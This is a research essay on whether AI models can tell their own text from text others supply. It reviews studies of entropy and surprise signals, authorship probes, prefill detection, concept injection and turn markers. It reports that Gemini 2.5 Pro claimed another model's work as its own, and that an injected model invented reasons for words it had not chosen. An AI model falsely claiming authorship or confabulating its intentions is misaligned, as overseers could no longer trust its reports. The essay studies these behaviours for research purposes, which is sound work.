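Many of these representations are easy to decode but have little effect on what the model does. The researchers tested this by steering, which means pushing the activations towards a chosen group's average. They steered towards entropy groups ranging from 0 to 0.93 nats, which should have changed the output entropy by about 0.93 nats if this direction controlled it. The output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Steering towards different *surprise* groups did change it by roughly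 the intended amount. The model's record of how surprising its input was therefore affects its confidence, while the entropy representation looks mostly like a by-product. A probe can still use the entropy representation, but only the surprise result supports the stronger claim that the model reacts to its own text.

To measure how strongly it reacts, they took a fixed text, added one more token, and recorded how much the entropy changed. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens and found a roughly linear relationship:

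ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprise of the added token, H is the entropy before it and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards. In the soup example, (S − H)/H is about −0.7 for "soup" and 6 for "stew". The slope a was similar for the chat model in a chat and on web text, and for the base model on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, so in a chat the entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

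That looks like an effect of being in the assistant's role, on top of the effect of surprise. However, the chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, which may determine much of what follows. Measuring β in the middle of replies would show how much of the effect comes from the role.

### When the model's own words don't fit

Another experiment separates authorship from how well a text fits its context. It relies on the chat model usually settling on a topic in advance. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the model one of two requests, "think of a food" or "Describe haggis", then prefilled its reply with "Haggis is" and let it continue. In the chat model, entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher after the open request, where the prefill probably conflicted with the model's plan. This held for all eight topics they tried. In the base model, entropy was higher after the specific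 request.

The chat model had itself produced these prefills in reply to the specific requests, yet the same words led to higher entropy when they didn't match what it was about to say. Entropy here tracks whether the text fits the model's current plan, which usually goes together with authorship but is a different property. This may even help in detecting prefills, because a monitor should catch a sentence copied from one of the model's other conversations.

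### Training a probe on authorship directly

A probe doesn't have to rely on entropy or surprise. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish a model's own summaries of BBC articles from the human-written ones that came with the articles. Each summary was one or two sentences long, and the classifier used the average of the activations across it. They scored the classifier by how often it ranks a random summary by the model above a random human one, where guessing gives 50%.

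| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe on activations | Average surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the article and instructions in view | 99.99% | 99.19% |
| With the summary alone | 99.16% | 47.86% |

The second method uses perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprise and so ranks summaries in the same order as average surprise does. It works well when the model can see what the summary is about, and fails when it can't. The probe works in both cases, so the activations must contain information about authorship that average surprise doesn't capture.

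The probe may have detected any difference between machine prose and BBC prose, since it only had to distinguish one model from human journalists. A probe that separated Llama's summaries from Qwen's would be better evidence of a signal of the model's *own* authorship. In the same paper, Ardoin and colleagues added a random vector to a model's activations while it wrote, and later recovered the vector from the activations of an unmodified copy processing the finished text. The copy received only the text, so the trace must have been in the choice of words.

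### Asking the model who wrote the text

Researchers can also ask a model whether it wrote a text. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama3-8b-Instruct could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while its base model could not. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), a follow-up to the entropy work, tested the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on short texts. The model gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. It also denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it processes at very low entropy, so its answers can't depend on low entropy alone. But it claimed summaries by its own base model with about the same confidence as its own, so its answers may reflect whether it *could* have written a text rather than whether it did.

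Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's answer about whether its reply was prefilled depends on a comparison with the user's request. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its reply, and asked for a verdict after it had finished. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama answered "prefilled" with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then edited the stored keys and values that later tokens use to look back at earlier ones, replacing those for the request "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

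The edit worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model apparently looks back at the request then to check whether the reply matches. The researchers also split the edit's effect in two. The part within the entropy and surprise subspace left the verdict unchanged, and the rest had the full effect. They conclude that explicit reports use a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

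Asvin G.'s follow-up makes this separation less clear. Steering along an entropy direction moved the probability of "Me" from about 0.99 to 0.05, so entropy-related activity can affect an explicit answer. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns a prefill in the current reply and the other a quoted summary. The steering also had nearly the same effect on human summaries as on the model's own. The model claimed every summary at one extreme and none at the other, which suggests that steering changed its readiness to say "Me" more than its ability to tell the texts apart. The effect came mainly from the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's own tokens, in either direction, made the model disclaim its own text.

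### Detection when nobody asks

Models rarely mention that a message has been replaced unless they are asked about it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 2,772 items each, built from 198 conversations. In each item, they either left one assistant message unchanged or replaced it, usually with a message by another model. They then asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the message. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating the replaced message higher in 80% of comparisons with an original one, where guessing would give 50%. Several GPT models scored below 50%. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases.

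This test asked models to spot a message that didn't fit the rest of a conversation. It doesn't show that models recognise their own writing, because the original messages came from public datasets, not from the tested models. In one item, the researchers inserted a formal, structured list of sources on local crime into a casual chat. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 85%, citing the change of style. GPT-4o-mini put it at 10%, although it had written the inserted message.

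A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing authorship. They found questions that a model consistently answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, then prefilled text arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these prefills, depending on where they were in the conversation, and never flagged untampered text. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the prefill. Changes in style mainly affected whether models flagged a prefill, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to those preferences.

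Some of the cues had nothing to do with writing. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful programming work as its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." A probe trained on transcripts like these could pick up the same cues, so its designers would need to remove leftover formatting and balance successes and failures between authors.

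Wang and colleagues could observe only what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether a model that carries on without comment has an authorship signal in its activations that never reaches the text, or computes one only when asked. The late edits to Llama's stored keys and values suggest that it computes explicit verdicts only when asked, but the effect on entropy occurs without any question.

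### Planting an intention

If a model judges authorship by looking back at what it was about to say, falsifying the record of its intentions should change its judgment. Lindsey tested this by asking Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilling the answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation with the direction for "bread" added to the activations at the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it.

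Two controls support Lindsey's interpretation. Injecting a different word didn't have the same effect, so the injection has to match the prefill. Injecting "bread" later, while the model was processing the question about its intentions, didn't work either, so the model's answer seems to depend on what it was representing before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Injecting about two thirds of the way through the layers, where the model detected injected thoughts best, didn't work. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word that appeared with the model's earlier prediction of it.

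Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried a version of this with pictures and found no such effect. They showed Gemma-3-27B a picture, asked for the main object, and prefilled either the right answer or a wrong, unrelated one. The model accepted the right answer as intended in 97% of trials and rejected the wrong one in 99%. Injecting the wrong object beforehand raised acceptance of the wrong answer to at most 1.3%.

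The failure may be due more to the task than to the model. Almost any word could come to mind after reading a sentence, so the model has little to check the answer against except its earlier state. A question about the main object in a picture has a right answer, and the model can check it by looking at the picture again. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also think that Gemma probably relied mainly on whether the answer matched the image. Testing Gemma on Lindsey's original task, which has no picture, would show whether the difference lies in the model.

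Even where the injection works, it shows that a model uses a record of its intentions, which isn't quite a record of authorship. If a user prefilled the word the model was about to choose, a check against that record would pass, because the text and the activations before it would be the same as if the model had sampled the word.

### Comparison with top-down control in the brain

This record of intentions is the closest counterpart to the top-down control signal in the brain that might mark an image as imagined. Both come from the process that produces the content, and neither depends on how vivid or strong that content is. Both also have exceptions. People recognise involuntary images as imagined, and Llama classifies famous texts as not its own even though they have low entropy.

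Despite this likeness, the signals are about different things. A control signal in the brain would accompany an image while the person forms it, and would distinguish imagining from seeing. The signals in language models concern text that is already in the input. Surprise, for example, can arise only after a token has arrived. These signals distinguish the model's own words, or words that fit its plans, from other people's.

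These signals therefore don't identify the source of content that the model never writes down. Suppose a model copies out a sentence and a probe finds "aquariums" in its activations. The concept may have come from an earlier user message, or the model may have generated it internally. The copied sentence is the model's own output in both cases, so an authorship signal that correctly identified it as such would not show where "aquariums" came from.

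## The view that source can only be inferred from the text

Llama could have lower entropy on its own answers without any record of having written them, because it could infer the likely author from the words. On the third view, no model or probe can do more than this, because once a sentence is in the input, the activations contain no evidence about its author beyond what the text and the model's own probabilities provide.

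### Why the same text gives the same activations

In a standard text transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the activations at a position therefore depend only on the tokens up to and including that position, which include the markers that show whose turn it is. Nothing else can change them, because the weights are fixed and the random draw that picks each token happens outside the network.

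Suppose a model answers "Think of a food" with "Haggis is a Scottish dish". In a second conversation, somebody makes the same request and types those words into the model's turn. The tokens and their order are the same, so the activations are too. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) use this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, where they train probes to detect when a model is making things up. They note that one can reconstruct the activations from the prompt and response alone, by running the text through the model.

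In symbols, let A be the author, T the whole text including the markers, and H the activations. Since H is a function of T,

P(A | T, H) = P(A | T).

Anyone who knows the text and can calculate how likely each author was to write it learns nothing more about the author from the activations. In statistical terms, the author (A) and the activations (H) are conditionally independent given the text (T).

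The activations don't lose any of the text either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for practically all settings of a transformer's weights, two different texts never produce identical activations at the last token. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and they can reconstruct the exact text from the activations at one layer. An ideal probe and an ideal reader of the text would therefore always agree about the author. But real readers don't know the model's probabilities, so the author may still be much easier to identify from the activations.

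"The same activations" needs a small qualification, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of addition. While a model writes, the software usually stores the keys and values for earlier tokens and reuses them, which changes that order. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) treats the resulting differences as negligible, but Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that they are systematic. They had three models solve maths problems in 16-bit arithmetic, both with stored keys and values and with everything recomputed at each step. The two methods always produced different text, even when tokens were chosen without randomness. In 32-bit arithmetic, the differences in wording disappeared.

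A very sensitive probe might therefore detect how the software processed a text rather than who wrote it. A prefill fed in one token at a time would leave the same trace as the model's own writing. The model's own text would lose that trace if the software recomputed the conversation for a later turn.

### How much the words can reveal

The words alone can be strong evidence of authorship. Suppose the model would write "dish" at some point in a sentence with probability 0.7, and another writer would with probability 0.5. If both are equally likely to be the author beforehand, the word "dish" changes the odds that the model wrote it from even to 1.4 to 1 (0.7/0.5), which is a probability of 1.4/2.4, or 58%.

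One such word is weak evidence, but the ratios for independent words multiply. Twenty words that each favour the model by 1.4 to 1 give odds of 1.4²⁰, or about 837 to 1, so the probability that the model is the author is over 99.8%.

However, twenty such words in a row would be unusual, because even the model would choose the favoured word only 70% of the time. Suppose there is one alternative at each point, which the model would choose with probability 0.3 and the other writer with probability 0.5. Each time the alternative appears, it multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by 0.6. The table compares the run of twenty favoured words with more typical runs.

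| Words observed | Odds that the model wrote them | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 favoured word | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 20 favoured words | 837 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 14 favoured words, 6 alternatives | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 70 favoured words, 30 alternatives | About 3,700 to 1 | 99.97% |

A typical sentence from this model would thus leave a fair amount of doubt, while a typical paragraph would leave almost none. Words in real text aren't independent, but the calculation still works if each probability takes the prompt and the earlier words into account. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes text as a sequence of tokens whose probabilities depend on what came before.

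The calculation also shows what surprise contributes. The logarithm of the ratio for one word is the difference between two surprises:

ln(0.7/0.5) = (−ln 0.5) − (−ln 0.7) = 0.69 − 0.36 ≈ 0.34.

The first term is how surprising the word would be if the other writer had produced it. The second is how surprising the word is given the model's own previous prediction. The model can work out the second term from that prediction, but this term is only half of the evidence.

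This helps to explain two results that seemed to count against a surprise signal. The Declaration of Independence is highly predictable for Llama, but anyone quoting it would write the same words, so low surprise is weak evidence of who produced the quotation. Ardoin and colleagues' probe, which beat average surprise when the article was missing, was trained on human summaries as well as Llama's, so it had probably learned something about how journalists write.

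More text doesn't help identify the writer if the other possible writer is the same model. If somebody asks a model the same question twice and pastes the second answer into the first conversation, each word is equally probable under both possible sources, so the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1 however long the answer is.

People usually have evidence beyond the text, because they remember writing it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls their self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution" because they rely on regularities in the writing, not on recall. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" found something like a memory, but the model computes its record of its intentions from the earlier text.

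The second and third views are therefore compatible on most of the evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not settle how a model recognises its own text. They suggest that it may use its writing style, the character of its default persona or a comparison with its stored intentions, and they suspect a mixture. A model could compute all three from the text. The views would conflict only if a probe could tell apart two authors of identical text, which is mathematically impossible for a standard transformer.

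### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to text that a model reads back, but not to the EEG experiment's comparison between an item someone was shown and one they imagined. In the language-model version of that comparison, one prompt states that the dot is at the upper left and the other makes the model work this out. Because the prompts differ, the activations can differ too, and a probe may be able to separate the two cases. But a successful probe might only be detecting that the words "upper left" occurred earlier, which anyone with access to the prompt could check by reading it.

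The same goes for differences between reading and writing. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns against treating activations during generation as an extension of those in the prompt, because the model increasingly produces its own context. A probe could distinguish the two sets of activations without contradicting the third view, since different text comes before each.

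Concept injection breaks the link between text and activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered a model's stored keys and values without letting it write any tokens under the influence of the injection, so the text stayed the same. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues, with a proof under practical assumptions, that no text prompt could produce the activations that steering creates. A probe for injected content might therefore detect that the activations are unnatural, which wouldn't help it recognise content that the model had generated itself.

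Asvin G. and Lindsey's edits to stored keys and values had a similar effect. The edits that made Llama overlook a prefill also worked in reverse. When Llama had chosen a topic freely, the researchers replaced the keys and values stored for the open request with those from a request for a specific topic. Llama then wrongly reported a prefill on all eight topics, at least for some timings of the edit, although the researchers had not changed its answer.

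The most important exception would be a model that reasons in continuous states, passing vectors from one step to the next without turning them into tokens. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) analyses a simpler system of this kind, a text generator whose next piece of text depends on both the visible text and a private memory of k bits. An outsider can still work out the probabilities for the next piece from the visible text alone, but the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible memory states. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Even then, the outsider learns only how probable each state is, not which one occurred.

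If a model has a private state, a sentence it reasoned its way towards could leave different activations from the same sentence typed in by someone else. A probe could then detect who wrote the sentence, and the third view would be wrong about that model.

### Turn markers as a cue

In ordinary chat models, the most obvious clue to authorship is the marker at the start of each turn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the effect of this marker alone. They put each of 150 short, neutral descriptions into a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user or the system, the role used for an operator's instructions. The three versions differed only in the marker and any formatting that came with it.

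To see whether the assistant version stood apart, they compared distances between the activations:

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system).

A ratio near 1 means all three versions are about equally far apart, and a small ratio means the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Qwen3.8-27B, the ratio was 0.98 for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" before the first layer, and 0.26 for the message itself after that layer. By the researchers' criterion, 13 of the 25 models set their own messages apart in this way, which Li and colleagues call a self-index.

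They then asked each model who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning itself, with a probability of 0.77 for messages in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models passed this test, all of them among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, all seven would fall within that group only 0.4% of the time. The bar for passing was fairly low, however, because a model had to answer "you" only ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed although it answered "you" for only about a quarter of its own messages.

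"Own" here means only that the message was in the assistant's turn. The researchers supplied the texts, so Qwen was wrong about who had written them when it answered "you". Li and colleagues argue that this is the right notion of source for a deployed model, because the conversation is its only record of what it wrote. For prefill detection, though, it means that the self-index marks a prefill as the model's own, as the third view would predict.

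The index also affects behaviour. The researchers tested this in six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At every layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most. Giving an assistant message the user version's values along those directions cut the rate of "you" to at most 7% in every case. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages more often, by widely varying amounts.

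A guessing game tested whether models use the index when nobody asks about authorship. A message announced that its writer had picked a secret number, so the model had to act as the picker if the message was its own and as the guesser if it was the user's. With gpt-oss-20b, the edits changed the model's role in 36 to 72% of games. With Qwen3.8-27B in non-reasoning mode, making the model's own message look like the user's had no effect, so the model must have had another way to track its role.

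The cue can be a minor piece of formatting. Qwen's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 with reasoning off, and the self-index disappeared from most layers. With reasoning on, Qwen still attributed 63% of its messages to itself. Two other models had a self-index without any added formatting, so the block doesn't explain the whole result. But a researcher who trains a probe on "assistant" and "user" messages could end up with a detector for empty reasoning blocks.

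### When markers and content disagree

Li and colleagues found that activations changed when they changed the marker and kept the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the marker and changed the author, which also affected the activations. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested which cue has the stronger effect when the two conflict. They gave models a picture with a mismatched caption, such as one about a person riding a horse, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption.

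Hua and colleagues scored each model by how often it described the requested source minus how often it described the other one, so that 1 is perfect, 0 is no preference and −1 is always wrong. The best of the 11 models scored close to 1. They then removed or swapped the markers for "image" and "caption" in three of the best models. If the models had relied only on these markers, removing them should have brought the score to about 0, and swapping them should have made it negative. The score fell in both cases but stayed well above 0.

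The models hardly needed markers to find the image, because image tokens look very different from text tokens. A linear probe could separate the two perfectly before the language model had processed them. For captions, performance dropped to about chance, since a caption is just one piece of text among others in the prompt. In one model, the wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers called the caption "text", the markers made little difference, but when they called it a "document", the model relied on the markers heavily.

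The image and the caption are both stimulus-driven, so these results don't concern imagination. But they suggest that markers matter most when the two sources have similar content. A model's own words and a user's words are both text and differ mainly in style, so they are more like the captions than the images.

The markers also affect later activations. In another test, Hua and colleagues copied the activations at the image and caption tokens from a run with markers into a run without markers. In two of the three models, the score for captions rose from near 0 to about 0.6. A probe applied in the middle of a message can therefore pick up the marker at its start, even if the researcher leaves the marker out of the data.

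Style is the other main cue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal signals of who is speaking follow a text's style as well as its label. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models flagged inserted reasoning much more often after another model had rephrased it, and less often when the inserted text imitated the tested model's own answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was best at recognising its own turns in programming transcripts and close to chance in chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, although a general sense of authorship should work in both settings.

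In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery identified a direction in the activations that the model uses when it claims to have written a text. Removing this direction reduced such claims from about 50% to under 30%, whether or not they were true. Ackerman and Panickssery link the model's ability to recognize its own text to its knowledge of its own writing style.

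Models don't always use the evidence they have. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name the model that wrote a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Only four or five of them ever named themselves. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that models' internal features clearly separate their own text from other text, yet the models fail to recognise their own text when shown a single text and asked whether they wrote it. So a wrong answer from a model doesn't show that a probe of its activations would fail.

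### Remembering who supplied a word

Psychologists test reality monitoring by asking people whether they saw a word or came up with it themselves. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a version of this task. On some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, while on others it received only the first word and had to generate a second. It then had to label the second word as given or self-generated.

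When the question came straight away, all six models were right about their own words 100% of the time. The prompt and the answer were both still in the conversation, so a simple program could get the same score by checking whether the second word was in the prompt. Ranjan and colleagues also attribute the result to looking the word up rather than inferring its source.

The models did worse on words they had been given, often because they had failed to copy them. In one condition, the smallest model, Gemma-3-12B, wrote a different word in 63% of these trials. The right answer is unclear when this happens, since the model did come up with the word it wrote.

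In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about source. Accuracy fell to 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied ones. Without feedback on their answers, the gap was wider, with accuracies of 38.5% and 76.3%. Ranjan and colleagues see a parallel with human memory, in which perceived items have richer detail. People doing similar tasks also tend to think they saw words they had only imagined.

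I think a bias towards answering "external" explains much of this gap. The two accuracies without feedback average 57%, and one version of Gemma-3-27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. On a measure that separates the ability to tell the sources apart from a preference for one answer, most models were close to chance without feedback, though Llama-3.3-70B was a clear exception. With feedback, Gemma-3-12B did worse than chance, so it could distinguish the sources to some extent but tended to swap the two labels.

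The comparison with human forgetting is also imperfect. The earlier pairs were part of the same conversation, so the text should still have shown who supplied each word, and the models apparently failed to look it up. But the earliest pairs may not have been available in every run. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default, and if a run exceeded it, those pairs would have dropped out and the models could only have guessed their sources. The researchers also analysed only the models' answers. A probe applied to the activations at the moment of the question could show whether the models had retrieved the source and then answered wrongly, or had never retrieved it.

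## Whether layers or token positions can stand in for time

When the text doesn't settle where some content came from, a defender of the transfer view can still point to timing, one way seen and imagined dots differ. For roughly the first tenth of a second after a dot appears, activity mostly travels forward from the eyes into the visual areas. After that, higher areas also send signals back. Imagery seems to skip the early, forward stage.

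A model also takes time to run, but how long depends on the chip, so a researcher who wants to copy the EEG analysis needs some other ordered series of steps. Ideally, only presented content could reach the early steps, and later results could feed back to earlier stages, as they do in the brain. The candidates are a transformer's layers, the token positions in its text, and the steps of a recurrent network.

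### Layers

Layers are the obvious stand-in for time because they have a fixed order, and researchers have already applied time generalisation to them. However, each token's vector passes through the layers only once, so information can move from layer 10 to layer 20 but not back during the same pass. If imagery depends on feedback, nothing like imagery can happen in a single pass.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, warns that layers mark successive transformations of a representation, not biological time, so a profile across layers isn't automatically like a sweep in the brain. Johnson and Redish reported such sweeps in 2007, from recordings in the hippocampus of rats. As a rat reached a difficult choice point, the activity briefly represented places further along one route, and then sometimes along the other. These were successive states of the same neurons, whereas layers 10 and 20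 are different parts of a network, so comparing them is more like comparing two brain areas than two moments.

Layers do have something like an early stage, though. In the text version of the dot experiment, a stated position can reach the word "tick" as soon as an attention layer copies it from earlier in the line. Suppose the copying happens at layer 5, while the model needs until layer 10 to work out a position that isn't stated. Attention at any layer reads only what the layer below produced at earlier tokens. So as long as the model writes nothing, the derived position can't appear before layer 10 at later tokens either.

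A position that a probe finds in the first few layers therefore almost certainly came from the text, although the model may have written that text itself. The reverse inference is weak, as it is for the early stage in the brain, because a stated position may also emerge late if it is hard to read, for instance when the prompt spells it out letter by letter. The layer where content first appears depends on how much computation it took, and generated content often, but not always, takes more.

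### Layers and the timing of brain responses

Some researchers have matched a model's layers to moments in the brain's activity. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine people with epilepsy while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They gave the same words to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model. For each layer, they fitted linear encoding models that predicted brain activity at times from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it, then noted when the prediction was best.

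Deeper layers matched later activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the correlation between layer number and best delay was 0.85, and in two other language areas it was above 0.9. In one of these, the temporal pole, the best delay ranged from about 100 milliseconds before the start of the word for layer 1 to about 400 milliseconds after it for layer 48. In an area near the early auditory cortex, the best delays showed no clear order across layers. Llama 2 gave similar results.

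A less interesting explanation for the ordering is that early layers represent the previous word and late layers the current one, with mixtures in between. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the intermediate layers with weighted averages of the first and last. The real layers produced a stronger ordering, so the order probably reflects what the layers compute. But neighbouring layers have very similar activations, since each layer only adds to the activations from the one before. The 48 layers therefore aren't independent observations, and their correlation makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

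One layer can also match several moments. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) used only layer 7 of GPT-2 XL, the best layer on average, to predict MEG responses. Predictions improved in the temporal lobes between 175 and 250 milliseconds, and in the frontal and anterior temporal lobes between 250 and 375 milliseconds. So a brain response at 300 milliseconds doesn't identify a particular layer.

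The podcast listeners heard every word, which is the main limitation of this study for the question of source. The alignment supports using layers as a rough guide to the order in which some brain areas process an incoming word. It doesn't make late layers a sign of imagery, because the late brain activity here was also a response to speech. Goldstein and colleagues note that activity before a word could be a prediction of that word or a remnant of earlier context, and decoding before the tone has much the same ambiguity. They also suggest that a recurrent network, which computes over time, may model a single language area better than a stack of layers does.

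### Token positions

A model writes its tokens one after another, so token positions are more like moments in time than layers are. Each token also becomes input on the next pass, so results from late layers can reach the early ones, but little information gets through this way. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations that produced it consist of thousands of numbers. In the brain, by contrast, feedback reaches the visual areas without passing through the eyes, which is how imagery can skip the first stage.

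Later tokens can also read stored activations from earlier ones. These carry much more information, but information stored at one layer can only affect higher layers. This limits how a model can keep track of a hidden dot. It might update the position at every tick from its previous result, or count the ticks and calculate the position directly from the count. The table gives the layer at which the position would first appear in a made-up model with 32 layers, if the first result takes ten layers and each further update takes three.

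| Ticks since the last stated position | Updating at every tick | Counting and calculating once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 10 |
| 2 | Layer 13 | Layer 10 |
| 4 | Layer 19 | Layer 10 |
| 8 | Layer 31 | Layer 10 |

The updating model runs out of layers after the eighth tick unless it writes the position down. A researcher could use this to find out how a model follows the dot. But a rising pattern wouldn't show that the movement was absent from the prompt, because the model might need exactly the same updates if every line contained the words "one step clockwise".

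### Seconds in a video model

Positions in a video have times attached, but they don't necessarily work like the time axis of an EEG recording. The predictor in V-JEPA 2, which Xie and Alanwar tested with hidden balls, fills in all the hidden parts of a clip together, rather than computing the scene at one second before the scene at two seconds.

In one test, the strip containing the ball's path became visible again for the last four frames. For each hidden moment, Xie and Alanwar checked whether the predictor's output was closer to the encoder's representation of the scene with the ball or without it. They had further trained this predictor on natural videos, often with part of the picture hidden until the end of the clip. When the last frames showed the ball, the output was closer to the representation with the ball in 32 to 100% of scenes throughout the gap. When the last frames showed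 an empty strip, the share fell to 5% by 0.8 seconds. The end of the clip had changed how the model represented earlier moments, which can't happen in a brain recording. In the released predictor, which lacked the extra training, showing the ball again affected only the moment right next to the final frames.

Each step in V-JEPA 2 covers two frames, so a step spans less time at a higher frame rate. If the model lost track of a hidden ball after a fixed time, it should keep track of the ball for more steps at a higher frame rate. This happened in one of the three model sizes, which kept track of the ball for about a quarter of a second at both 15 and 30 frames per second. The other two lost it after one or two steps at every frame rate, so for them a loss "after 0.3 seconds" mostly reflects the frame rate the researchers chose.

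From the encoder's activations, Xie and Alanwar could tell whether a closed box contained a ball with 91 to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder may be drawing on the frames from before the box closed rather than holding the ball in memory, because it processes the whole clip at once.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, another video model in the study, is closer to a real sequence because it predicts video tokens in order, using only earlier ones. After a ball had spent about one second in a stationary box, the model assigned a higher probability to the ball being there than it did in a control where the ball had left the scene. This happened in 97% of cases, and in 87% after two seconds. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%. How long hidden content lasts therefore depends heavily on whether the hidden object is moving, so duration alone would be a poor sign of whether content is internally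 generated or stimulus-driven.

### Recurrent steps

A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step to a state that it carries forward. Each step can use everything in the state from the previous step, so results return to the same units without first becoming text. A researcher can also cut off the input and let the network keep running, which is the closest match to a person who watches a dot and then imagines it.

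World models of the Dreamer type work this way. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns what to do by practising in episodes that its world model imagines. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives the general form of such a model, which comes down to three lines:

memory: h(t) = H(h(t − 1), z(t − 1), a(t − 1))

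scene, with an image: z(t) ~ q(z | h(t), x(t))

scene, without an image: z(t) ~ p(z | h(t))

Here h is the model's memory, a is the action the agent took, x is the current camera image, and z is a compact description of the current scene. The sign ~ means the model draws z at random from a distribution. The posterior q uses the image, while the prior p is a prediction made without it. Suppose a ball has rolled behind a post and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. Then p gives each side a probability of 50%. Once an image shows the ball on the left, q gives the left a probability close to 100%.

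Hafner and colleagues penalise the difference between the two distributions during training, so p learns to predict what q will contain once the image arrives. This pushes perceived and imagined scenes into the same format, which favours the transfer view, but it also tends to remove any sign of whether a scene was perceived or imagined. If a scene is perfectly predictable and the model has learned it perfectly, p and q are identical, and no probe can tell from z whether there was an image. They differ only where the image adds something the model hadn't predicted, or where the model predicts badly.

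The memory h is even less informative at the first step without an image. It depends only on earlier steps, so it is the same as it would have been with an image. A source probe therefore has to use z or wait for the next step.

The steps of a Dreamer model also match EEG time only partly. The model normally takes one step per image, and its steps follow events in the world. The EEG decoders distinguished stages in the response to a single dot, such as 100 and 300 milliseconds after it appeared. To compare early and late stages of the response to one image, a researcher would need a recurrent network that takes several steps per image.

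### Testing a position probe on imagined scenes

To follow the EEG design, a researcher would run a world model with its camera on while a ball appears in random positions, and train a linear probe to read the ball's position from z. In new episodes, the researcher would turn the camera off after a few steps. The model would then draw each z from p and pass it to the next step, and the researcher would apply the same probe without retraining it.

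*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes running a model this way, with each predicted scene replacing the missing image features. The imagined episode also needs a correct answer to compare with. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a method that would provide one. It replays the actions from a recorded episode and compares each predicted state with the state the model infers from the recording.

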